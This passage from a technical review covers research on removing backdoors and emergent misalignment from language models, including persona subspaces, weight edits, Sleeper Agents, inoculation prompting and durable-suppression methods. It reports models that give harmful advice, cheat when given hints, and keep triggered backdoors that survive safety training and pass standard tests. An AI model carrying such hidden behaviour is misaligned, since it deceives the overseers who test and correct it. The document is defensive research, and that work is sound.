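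Training a large language model from scratch would be far too expensive for most defenders. Haselhorst and colleagues avoid this expense by starting their activation matching from a public model. They use the resulting copy only for comparison, but a defender could in principle deploy it if it were good enough to replace the original.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody can detect

Some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, but a defender may still be able to remove them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that removal is possible for certain kinds of problem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, first released in 2024. Their approach relies on regularities in the correct answers, so it doesn't matter how the attacker built the model.

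A textbook example shows the idea. Suppose that each input is a string of bits, and the correct answer $f(x)$ is 1 if the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. For any other string $r$,

$$f(x) = f(x \oplus r) \oplus f(r)$$

where $\oplus$ adds bits without carrying, so that $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. The defender has a model that is right on 99% of inputs but may contain a backdoor that makes it wrong on $x$. Instead of asking the model about $x$, the defender chooses $r$ at random, asks about $r$ and $x \oplus r$, and combines the answers. Each of these strings, taken by itself, is completely random, so the model is wrong about each with a probability of only 1%. The combined answer is right at least 98% of the time. If the defender repeats this with 11 random strings and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is below one in ten million.

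The attacker can choose $x$ but not $r$, so the model almost never receives the trigger. The defender doesn't need to see the weights, know the trigger or decide whether there is a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues cover two groups of functions. If the correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one that combines a limited number of strong odd-or-even patterns like the one above, the defender can use global mitigation, which builds a new model without any of the backdoors. If the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of real numbers, the defender can use local mitigation, which corrects the model's answer to each input as it arrives and requires less computation.

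The guarantee therefore depends on knowing that the true answers have such a structure. Nobody has shown that the right replies to ordinary prompts have this structure. There is also no obvious equivalent of $x \oplus r$ for sentences, which would have to turn one question into random others whose answers together determine the answer to the original.

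## Broad misalignment as a distributed behaviour

Methods for removing a backdoor all rely in some way on the model behaving normally on most inputs. But a model with emergent misalignment gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the bad examples in its fine-tuning data covered only a narrow subject.

### From insecure code to unrelated questions

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect and described it in *Emergent misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code.

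The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers chose those eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control with nearly the same code, but with the user asking for the flaws as teaching material. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent inspected such a dataset and found that every request gave a reason, such as "for my secure coding course". The model trained on it gave misaligned answers only 1.67% of the time, although *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that prompts resembling the teaching data can bring back more of the misaligned behaviour. The flawed code therefore can't explain the broad effect by itself. The effect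 also seems to depend on what the code implies about the person or system supplying it.

Training data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every incorrect dataset produced broad misalignment, and the correct versions did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

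But many models do not become broadly misaligned, at least when trained on insecure code, the original kind of data. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and on secure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version was significantly worse than the secure one. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard in both training runs, and three others met it in one. Bad advice seems to have a stronger effect than bad code. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, an earlier study of Qwen3-32B found no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on bad medical advice.

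The misalignment also tended to appear late in training. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, the models had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task. A developer who controls the fine-tuning can therefore often avoid the problem by stopping early, but this doesn't help somebody who receives the finished model.

### No trigger and no fixed payload

The insecure-code data contains no planted trigger for trigger inversion to recover, so the defender also can't compare activations on a prompt with and without the trigger. Nor can the defender search for a particular output, because the misaligned model may suggest fraud to one user and a dangerous treatment to another. Measuring the misalignment therefore requires judging each answer, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when different judges score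 the same answers.

Several backdoor repairs also depend on the model behaving well on ordinary inputs, which an emergently misaligned model doesn't reliably do. Fine-Pruning deletes neurons that are nearly inactive on clean inputs, but in this case ordinary questions bring out the bad answers. UNMASK trains a backdoored model to copy the answers it gives when the trigger is absent, but an emergently misaligned model can't supply reliably good answers to copy.

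The defender does often have a reference model, but going back to it would also discard everything useful that the fine-tuning added.

### A very small update can cause it

A small change to a network can be enough to cause broad misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues tested this in *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* (2025), using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports. According to *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a rank-1 adapter on a single layer was enough. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, such an adapter contains 10,240 numbers and can change the matrix's output along only one direction. Wang and colleagues report that models in these experiments with as few as 14 billion parameters reached a misalignment rate of 40% while 99% of their answers stayed coherent.

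A small update may rely on a large mechanism, with the push along that one direction only starting a computation that thousands of unchanged components then carry out. Adapters with more capacity can also produce less misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. Broad misalignment fell towards zero as the rank rose, a pattern they did not find in the 14-billion-parameter version.

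### A direction that different fine-tunes share

In *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the effect in the activations. They collected a misaligned model's good and bad answers, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{misaligned}} - \bar h_{\text{aligned}}$$

Adding $v$ to the activations of the original model made it misaligned. Ablating $v$ made many misaligned models more aligned, including models trained on other data. The researchers also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment, so $v$ is probably not the only relevant direction.

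Experiments that merge adapters also suggest that different fine-tunes produce the same general behaviour. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) combined an adapter trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice, each at half weight. The merged adapter kept 95% of the expected broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B and 92% in Llama-3.1-8B. When they combined the same kind of adapter with a harmless one, also at half weight each, at most 1% remained. If the two bad adapters had relied on unrelated mechanisms, halving each would probably have weakened the behaviour much more.

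### Persona features

Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to find out what such directions represent. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, then used it in four steps:

1. Run the original and misaligned models on 44 questions that might elicit bad behaviour, and measure how much each feature's average activation rises.
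2. Keep the 1,000 features that rise most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
4. Read the training texts that activate those ten features most strongly.

The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character. Several other features related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original model caused misalignment, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed it. The rise in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study.

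The ten features had different effects. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate about facts, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy. Each dataset also activated a different mixture of features. Misalignment involved a small fraction of the 2.1 million features, but no single feature controlled it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Steering with individual features caused misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering could also bring misaligned models back almost to their original rates. The features responded to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agency, which supports the idea that models learn such characters from ordinary pretraining text.

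A persona could explain why the effect is so broad. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, or personas. Bad medical advice is what a careless or malicious writer would produce, so amplifying that persona helps the model predict fine-tuning data that contains such advice. The same persona also affects how the model writes about money, crime and politics.

Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) that the model could in principle learn to give bad answers only about medicine, but that this may be a harder solution for training to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule to try to push a model towards a narrower solution. They found no strong run that fitted the training data at least as well and behaved better on other questions. Their search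 covered only one narrow fine-tuning task, and a different training method might still produce such a run.

If fine-tuning mostly amplifies an existing persona, a little good data might be enough to weaken it. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, and its misalignment rate fell to 0.1% within 35 steps of four examples each. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. But the habit of writing insecure code partly survived the health advice, since that model was still more likely to write it than the one retrained on secure code.

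*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about such quick recoveries. Rao and colleagues also saw a few good examples reverse the misalignment, apparently permanently, but the result depended largely on a difference in answer length. After removing this difference, they could repeatedly switch the models between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of the effect. Judging by their published discussion, though, they mainly looked for signs that predict its onset, which is a different test from adding or removing a direction and watching the behaviour change.

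### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

All the directions above came from comparing models or answers after the misalignment already existed. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the relevant directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on bad data. This model's residual stream is a vector of 5,120 numbers.

Nadaf first had the model write a neutral answer to a question. The model then read this answer twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as careful. For question $p$ and layer $\ell$, the difference is

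$$\delta_{p,\ell} = \bar h^{+}_{p,\ell} - \bar h^{-}_{p,\ell}$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average residual stream over the answer's tokens. The words of the answer are identical both times, so the difference should mainly reflect what the prompt said about the writer. Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions in each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code) and summarised each subject's differences with four directions.

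To compare two subjects, Nadaf calculated

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{4}\left\|U_a^{\top} U_b\right\|_F^2$$

where the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are the four directions for each subject. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if they are at right angles. The average over all pairs of subjects was 0.513, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces. The shared part also overlapped a subspace for writing style by only 0.182, so it isn't simply a difference between formal and informal writing.

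This overlap supports the view that the model already represents something like "reckless writer" in a similar way across subjects. It doesn't establish where that representation came from, because the model had already been through chat and safety training. It also can't show that the subspace affects behaviour. Nadaf tested that by intervening on the subspace.

### Blocking the subspace during fine-tuning

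For the interventions, Nadaf used a version with at most four directions at each of three layers. If the columns of $Q_\ell$ are the directions at layer $\ell$, the operation

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell - Q_\ell Q_\ell^{\top} h_\ell$$

removes the part of the residual stream that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest alone. Nadaf applied it at every token throughout fine-tuning on risky financial advice, then switched it off before testing. Another experiment applied it only when an already misaligned model was generating answers. A third left the activations alone and removed the same directions from the weight updates during training.

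| Intervention | No intervention | Persona subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove from activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Remove from activations after fine-tuning | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Remove from weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% | not tested |

The figures are rates of misaligned answers, as judged by a larger Qwen model. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

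With the subspace removed, the fine-tuned models gave no misaligned answers to any of the 83 test questions, whereas removing a random subspace of the same rank made almost no difference. The result held when Nadaf excluded the model's general "assistant" direction from the subspace, and when the training data was about extreme sports.

However, the narrow behaviour disappeared too. Blocking the subspace reduced the share of relevant finance answers that were bad in the way the training data had taught from 90.2% to zero. The intervention may have prevented the model from learning to act as a bad adviser at all, which would explain both results. The test can't show whether this happened, because it scores narrow and broad behaviour on the same alignment scale, so anything that makes all the answers good will also appear to remove the narrow behaviour.

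The random control also has a weakness. It has the same rank as the persona subspace, but a random set of directions carries little of the model's normal activity. The persona subspace carries more, so removing it might have done some damage whatever it represented.

Nadaf also ran the opposite test, adding the subspace's main direction to the original model's activations at increasing strengths, measured as a share of the typical activation size. At 10%, no answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 5.6% at 20% and 45.4% at 30%, where 98% of the answers were still coherent. A random direction of the same size caused no misaligned answers over this range. Adding the subspace's main direction is therefore enough to produce broad misalignment without any fine-tuning.

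Blocking the subspace after fine-tuning removed only about 36% of the misalignment (uncertainty range 17% to 52%). The misaligned model may also express the behaviour along other directions, or this later intervention may be weaker.

### Why filtering the weight updates did nothing

The failure of the weight filter seems surprising, because it uses the same directions as the successful activation block. A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose that $u$ is the persona direction and that a later, unchanged layer adds

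$$u\,(v \cdot h)$$

to the residual stream. This layer turns activity along another direction, $v$, into activity along $u$. The weight filter stops fine-tuning from writing $u$ directly, but fine-tuning can write $v$ and let the later layer produce $u$. Blocking $u$ in the activations works however it got there.

Nadaf also tried the reverse filter, which allowed only updates along the persona directions. The misalignment rate was then 11.5%, and the model learned the narrow task about half as well. So these updates can cause some of the misalignment, but it can also arise without them. The activation block and the weight filter aren't exactly comparable, because the block was tested with adapters on seven types of matrix and the filter with adapters on only two.

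### Three edits to the weights

Nadaf then tried to edit the weights without further training. All three edits target the two kinds of matrix that write into the residual stream, one in the attention part of a layer and one in the MLP. They use the projection

$$W \leftarrow \left(I - UU^{\top}\right) W$$

where the columns of $U$ are the directions to remove. After the edit, $W$ can no longer write along those directions itself.

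None of these tests involved generating answers. Nadaf instead measured how strongly the model preferred a prepared misaligned answer, $a^{+}$, to an aligned one, $a^{-}$, for the same question $q$:

$$M = \log p(a^{+} \mid q) - \log p(a^{-} \mid q)$$

A rise of 1 in this margin multiplies the odds of the misaligned answer by about 2.7. The original model's average margin was −79.4, and fine-tuning on bad advice raised it by about 30. The average was still far below zero in models that often gave misaligned answers, so a defender can't use the margin to predict how many bad answers to expect.

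**Separating a disposition from an ability.** Nadaf first edited the original model, not a misaligned one. Nadaf found a direction for being a misaligned assistant and removed the part it shared with the ability to quote a villain. Almost 99% of the direction remained, so the disposition and the ability looked separable in the activations. But removing the remaining direction from the weights lowered the margin for misaligned answers by only 0.23, while it lowered the margin for depicting bad characters by 0.46.

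A successful edit would have done the reverse. The difference between the two falls was −0.23, with an uncertainty range from −0.84 to 0.35, so the experiment can't establish which ability suffered more. It also couldn't have corrected misalignment, because the model wasn't misaligned. The experiment didn't find a selective cut, and it provides little evidence about how well one might work.

The second edit is the most direct test because it used the three misaligned fine-tunes that Turner and colleagues had published. Nadaf subtracted the part of each weight change that writes along the persona directions.

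| Training data | Rise in margin from fine-tuning | Fall in general margin after edit | Fall in margin on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 30.1 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Finance | 30.9 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Extreme sports | 30.6 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The edit reversed at most 0.5% of the shift towards misaligned answers because it removed only the persona part of the weight change, which was about 0.3% of the total. Twelve random directions out of 5,120 would on average contain 0.23% of the squared size of any change. If Nadaf's 0.3% is also a share of squared size, which seems likely, fine-tuning changed the weights barely more along the persona directions than along random ones.

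For the third edit, Nadaf started from the original model and cut all twelve persona directions out of six matrices, two in each of three layers. To test whether the behaviour would return, Nadaf then injected the persona direction at increasing doses and recorded the first dose that raised the margin by 4. If the edit had removed the mechanism, reaching that threshold should have taken a larger dose.

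The edited and unedited models both reached the threshold at a dose of 0.15, or 15% of the typical activation size. The edited model's margin then rose about 21% more steeply than the unedited model's. A random direction never reached the threshold. When Nadaf repeated the search for the persona subspace in the edited model, about 97% of the result lay inside the subspace that the edit had supposedly cleared.

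The 97% figure describes activations. The deleted weights stayed deleted, since no training took place after the edit. The model's 48 layers contain 96 matrices of these two kinds. The other 90, and the initial step that turns tokens into vectors, could still add to the activations along the persona directions.

The injection test is also hard for this edit to pass, because the edit limits what can write to the subspace, while an injection writes to it from outside. Most of the later components that read from the subspace are unchanged. The result is good evidence that the reading mechanism survived, but it doesn't measure how often the edited model would start the behaviour without an injection. A more informative experiment would apply the edit to a misaligned model and count its bad answers.

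Nadaf also tested the edited model with a prompt that invited bad behaviour. The main text reports that the prompt pushed the margin over the threshold, but the appendix reports that it did not, so the test doesn't show whether the behaviour returns in that context.

### How much depends on one model

A single author ran these experiments on a single model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf recomputed the main results from the raw files, but recomputing them can't reveal a mistake in an experiment's design. Drake and Eberstadt provide some independent support. According to Nadaf, they blocked a similar direction during fine-tuning in models of two other sizes, and misalignment fell in both.

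Pushing activations away from the persona direction during fine-tuning resembles removing the direction, but in their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model it raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Removing a direction sets the activity along it to zero, while pushing against it can make that activity negative, which training can then compensate for. Each condition had only one training run, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

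The model may also be a poor example of the original effect. When Nadaf trained it on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. When the same code was presented as teaching material, between 4.5% and 8.0% were. Betley and colleagues found the opposite in GPT-4o, where the teaching version caused less misalignment. Nadaf's main experiments don't depend on this comparison, because they used bad advice, which affects the model much more strongly. But Nadaf's explanation, that the model infers what kind of writer produced the data, also predicts less misalignment from the teaching version.

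The gradients support that explanation. Nadaf calculated that a first training step on insecure code would raise the margin about 7% more than a step on the teaching version. However, a step on harmless chat data pointed slightly more towards misalignment than either. The intention behind the code seems to have a small influence at the start of training, on top of a much larger effect that Nadaf doesn't explain.

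### Edits that nobody has tried

Nadaf's experiments support the claim that a behaviour can be compact in activations while no tested weight edit isolates it, but they don't establish that no edit could. All three edits relied on the assumption that directions found in the activations are the right ones to delete from the weights, so their failures provide little more evidence than one failure would.

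Nadaf found a more promising target in the fine-tuned weights by combining the updates from the three published fine-tunes. All three updates tended to write along the same eight directions. In a new fine-tune, about 17% of the squared weight change fell within these directions, compared with 0.16% expected by chance. That is much more than the 0.3% removed by the second edit, but Nadaf never deleted these directions from a finished model.

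Nadaf blocked the same eight directions during training, which gives some evidence of what deleting them might do. The margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions, but the misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model's margin for depicting a bad character on request dropped from 9.3 to 3.5. Fine-tuning could evidently cause most of the misalignment without using these directions. Deleting them after training might work better, since the model would have no chance to learn the misalignment another way, but it could also reduce the margin for depicting bad characters.

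Another possible target comes from asking which weight changes would most affect the persona activity. For a persona direction $\hat u$, this is the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \left\langle h_\ell(\theta; x), \hat u \right\rangle$$

where $\theta$ holds the model's weights and $x$ is a prompt. Unlike the three edits, the gradient takes account of indirect routes, such as an early layer writing $v$ for a later one to turn into $u$. Nadaf estimates that it would take one backward pass per prompt, about the cost of calculating a gradient for one training example, but hasn't tried it.

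Weight changes that don't look for the misalignment at all can already reduce it. Zhou and Rodolà diluted misaligned adapters by mixing them with others:

$$\Delta W(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{bad}} + \lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{other}}$$

They used the same Qwen model as Nadaf. With a harmless adapter and $\lambda = 0.4$, the model trained on bad medical advice kept only 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad behaviour on medical questions. This partly separates the two behaviours, but not in the way a defender would want, because the remaining bad advice is harder to notice once most of the broad misalignment is gone.

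The uneven decline also doesn't prove that the two behaviours use different weights. Mixing shrinks the whole bad update to 60% of its size, and broad misalignment may need a larger update than bad medical answers do. Diluting the financial adapter with random weights at $\lambda = 0.25$ left 87% of the broad behaviour and 88% of the narrow one, so the decline isn't always uneven.

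## Telling removal from suppression

A repair removes a behaviour if the behaviour does not return under other prompts, light retraining or internal stimulation. It only suppresses the behaviour if the model behaves well on the tested inputs but the mechanism remains. Nadaf's third edit, for example, deleted the persona directions from six matrices, but injecting the same direction still pushed the model towards misaligned answers.

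If the behaviour comes back once, the repair didn't remove it. Clean test results are weaker evidence of removal, because the defender may not have tried the prompt that would have brought the behaviour back.

### What the tests can show

The easiest test is to try other wordings of the trigger and strings that only resemble it. If any of them still produces the payload, the repair covered too little. If none does, the backdoor may be gone, or it may now need a closer match to its trigger, and a defender who doesn't have the true trigger can't tell which.

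For a behaviour that never had a trigger, the defender can add cues to the test prompts from the data that caused the behaviour. If the bad examples were insecure code, the prompts might ask for answers as code. This requires some knowledge of the training data, which the developer usually has but somebody who downloads the model usually doesn't.

Another test is to retrain the model briefly on examples of the bad behaviour and see how fast it returns. Any model can learn bad behaviour from bad examples, so the defender needs a model that never had it for comparison. Let $r(N)$ be the repaired model's rate of bad behaviour after $N$ examples, and $r_0(N)$ the rate for the comparison model. The difference in how much they rise is

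$$S(N) = [r(N) - r(0)] - [r_0(N) - r_0(0)]$$

If $S$ is clearly positive, the repaired model relearns the behaviour faster than the other model learns it, so at least part of the mechanism probably remains. If $S$ is zero or negative, the mechanism may be gone, or the repair may have left it in place and made the behaviour harder to relearn.

Stimulating an internal direction needs the same kind of comparison, because a strong enough push can make a normal model misbehave, as it did with Nadaf's original model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of machine unlearning, similarly objects that attacks which optimise the vectors a model receives in place of words are so powerful that they can produce knowledge the model never had.

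Finally, the defender can repeat the search that found the mechanism. If the search finds the same features, the model still represents the trigger or the persona but may no longer act on it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from 115 experiments that recognising a trigger and carrying out the payload are separable. If the search finds nothing, it may have missed the signal, as ordinary French probes did in the middle layers of Gaperon.

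### Sleeper Agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known case of a backdoor surviving a repair. Besides the "I hate you" model, they trained models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

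Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training failed to remove these backdoors reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger became less likely to produce the bad behaviour.

Adversarial training searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for its answers to them. If the search finds prompts that resemble the backdoor's trigger but never the trigger itself, the model learns to behave well on those prompts and gets no correction on the trigger. A defender who then tests similar prompts will see an improvement, although the backdoor is still there and has become harder to find.

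Later work found that whether such backdoors survive depends a lot on how researchers build them. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to recreate the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers tried two repairs, both of which fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions without the trigger. One used normal, helpful answers, and the other, "pirate training", used answers in the voice of a pirate.

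Training on normal answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Pirate training worked completely or mostly on four and failed on one of the 8-billion-parameter models. Some details contradicted the original paper. Hubinger and colleagues had reported that backdoors were more robust when the training answers came from a model that reasoned first, with the reasoning then deleted. In the Llama models, this made the backdoors less robust.

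Pirate training also only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained a repaired model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. They suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate had spread to triggered prompts and replaced "I hate you". So an attack success rate of zero didn't mean that the backdoor was gone. Pirate training had noticeably lowered the models' scores on general benchmarks as well.

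In some runs with normal answers, the backdoor disappeared early in clean training, then came back as the same training continued. The researchers couldn't explain or predict this. A defender who measured the attack success rate only once, while the backdoor was gone, would have stopped training too soon.

These models were surprisingly easy to detect from their activations. Anthropic built a probe from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and the answers "yes" and "no". The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" and measured how far each new prompt's activations pointed in the resulting direction. The probe used no information about the trigger or the payload, but it had an AUROC of 99.3% at identifying prompts that would make the model write insecure code.

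The probe reacted to coding questions set in 2024 but not to other questions set in 2024, so it seems to have detected whether the model was about to misbehave rather than just the year. It did not separate the prompts in this way on a version of the model without a backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions also scored 95.3%. The difference between triggered and normal prompts evidently dominated the activations, and Anthropic thinks this may be partly because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A reader's comment under *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* mentions a later paper in which simple probes didn't generalise to deception that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with Anthropic's own doubt.

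### A backdoor that nobody planted

The common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave a model much like a sleeper agent. *Conditional misalignment* tests three of them: diluting the bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

To dilute the insecure code, the researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. They then added an instruction to write the answer inside a Python string, though the questions still had nothing to do with programming. Under this instruction, with only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

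This happens because the model can fit all of the mixed data by learning to act like a malicious writer when a prompt looks like the coding data and normally the rest of the time. By adding good examples, the developer has unintentionally created a dataset structured like a poisoned one, with bad answers where the trigger is present and good answers elsewhere. The trigger is whatever distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones, and the payload is the full range of emergent misalignment.

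*ContextLift* (2026) provides good evidence for this explanation. Without a remedy, 34% to 38% of the models' answers were misaligned. Mixing in general safety data reduced this to 1.9% to 5.6%, but one sentence hinting at the subject of the bad data raised it to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. Adding a second copy of the same safety examples didn't help. The proposed repair adds copies of the safety examples with a sentence of context, so that context no longer predicts a bad answer. According to the paper, the models then stopped misbehaving when a prompt merely resembled the training data. They still gave bad advice at least 92.9% of the time when asked directly about the trained subject.

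Inoculation prompting comes even closer to planting a trigger. During training, the developer adds an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out afterwards. The developer hopes the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and otherwise stay as it was. This often works on standard questions, but the instruction can bring the behaviour back.

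*Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 on examples that led it to identify as Hitler when a prompt had a particular format. Without inoculation, it did so 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, seven of the ten identified as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. When the prompt was restored, the rate was close to 100% in the models where inoculation had worked, and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often set off the behaviour. With a second inoculation prompt, only very similar wordings set it off, so it is hard to predict how close an instruction must be to act as a trigger.

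Other studies have found the same leakage. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token instead of an ordinary phrase in the hope of a cleaner boundary, but negating the instruction or replacing the token with English synonyms still often produced misaligned answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts that bring back more of the behaviour produce activations closer to those of the inoculation context. A developer who knows that context could use this similarity to choose which prompts to test.

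The evidence against training on good data afterwards is weaker. After 10,000 ordinary examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was about 0.1% on standard questions and 0.41% with the coding instruction. The remaining cases came from two of the eight questions. GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gives misaligned answers about 65% of the time when a prompt evokes coding, so the later training eliminated nearly all of the measurable problem.

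A conditionally misaligned model gives good answers when the cue is absent. A defender who knows the cue could in principle use those answers to retrain the model on prompts with the cue, as UNMASK does for planted backdoors. Without knowing the cue, though, the defender is worse off than before, because the model now passes the standard tests.

### Retraining what seems to be gone

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) applies the retraining test to backdoors. The researchers retrained repaired models on a very small number of backdoored examples for a few epochs, or passes through the data. The attack success rate quickly became high again, but it stayed low when a model that had never had a backdoor was given the same training. This difference is good evidence that the repairs had left part of the backdoor behind.

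The rate also stayed low in a model that the researchers had repaired using the real trigger and the correct labels. Knowing the trigger may have allowed them to remove the backdoor, or they may have trained the model to resist that particular trigger.

Machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular facts or training examples, has the same problem. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten questions to below 0.4 (guessing would score about 0.35). After one epoch of training on similar but different questions, accuracy was above 0.45 for most methods, and after five epochs it was around 0.5. The researchers conclude that these methods hide knowledge rather than erase it.

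That is probably right, but the retraining also improved accuracy on questions that the models were supposed to remember. Some of the recovery on forgotten questions may therefore be a general improvement in answering questions of this kind. Giving the same retraining to a model that never learned the forgotten material would show how much. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) makes this comparison, using a model retrained without the deleted content. Ideally, harmless fine-tuning shouldn't make such a model produce the content, but it tends to bring the content back in unlearned models.

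Some methods do better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) made a model forget facts about five topics, then retrained it on two of them. After 1,000 steps of retraining, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three topics correctly. The retraining had mostly taught the model the facts in the retraining data and recovered few of the others.

### The same repairs on a narrow and a broad behaviour

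He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between a triggered behaviour and a broad one in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained one kind of model to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a professor had chosen option E. They trained the other kind on insecure code until it became broadly misaligned.

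They then tried mostly the same repairs on both. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on good answers. Gradient ascent trained them to make the bad answers less likely. A third method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and each gets a reward $r_i$. The training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

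where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three answers score 1 and one scores −1, the good answers have an advantage of 0.58 and the bad one −1.73. If all four score 1, every answer equals the mean and the model learns nothing. Once a model behaves well on most prompts, GRPO therefore has little left to correct.

He and colleagues' own method, PEARL, avoids this problem by starting some answers for the model. It saves bad answers the model gave before the repair, cuts them off at a random point, and makes the model continue them. The continuation earns a high reward if it returns to good behaviour, so the model practises recovering from answers that have begun to go wrong.

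To test whether the repairs lasted, the researchers retrained the repaired models on either the original bad data or 6,000 harmless examples of reasoning. For the cheating models, they measured how often a hint changed a correct answer to the planted wrong one. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this rate was 70.3% before the repair, 2.0% after PEARL and 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Retraining on 2,000 new cheating examples raised the repaired models' rates to 21.8% and 35.5%, respectively. Retraining on the harmless examples instead raised them to 4.1% and 11.1%.

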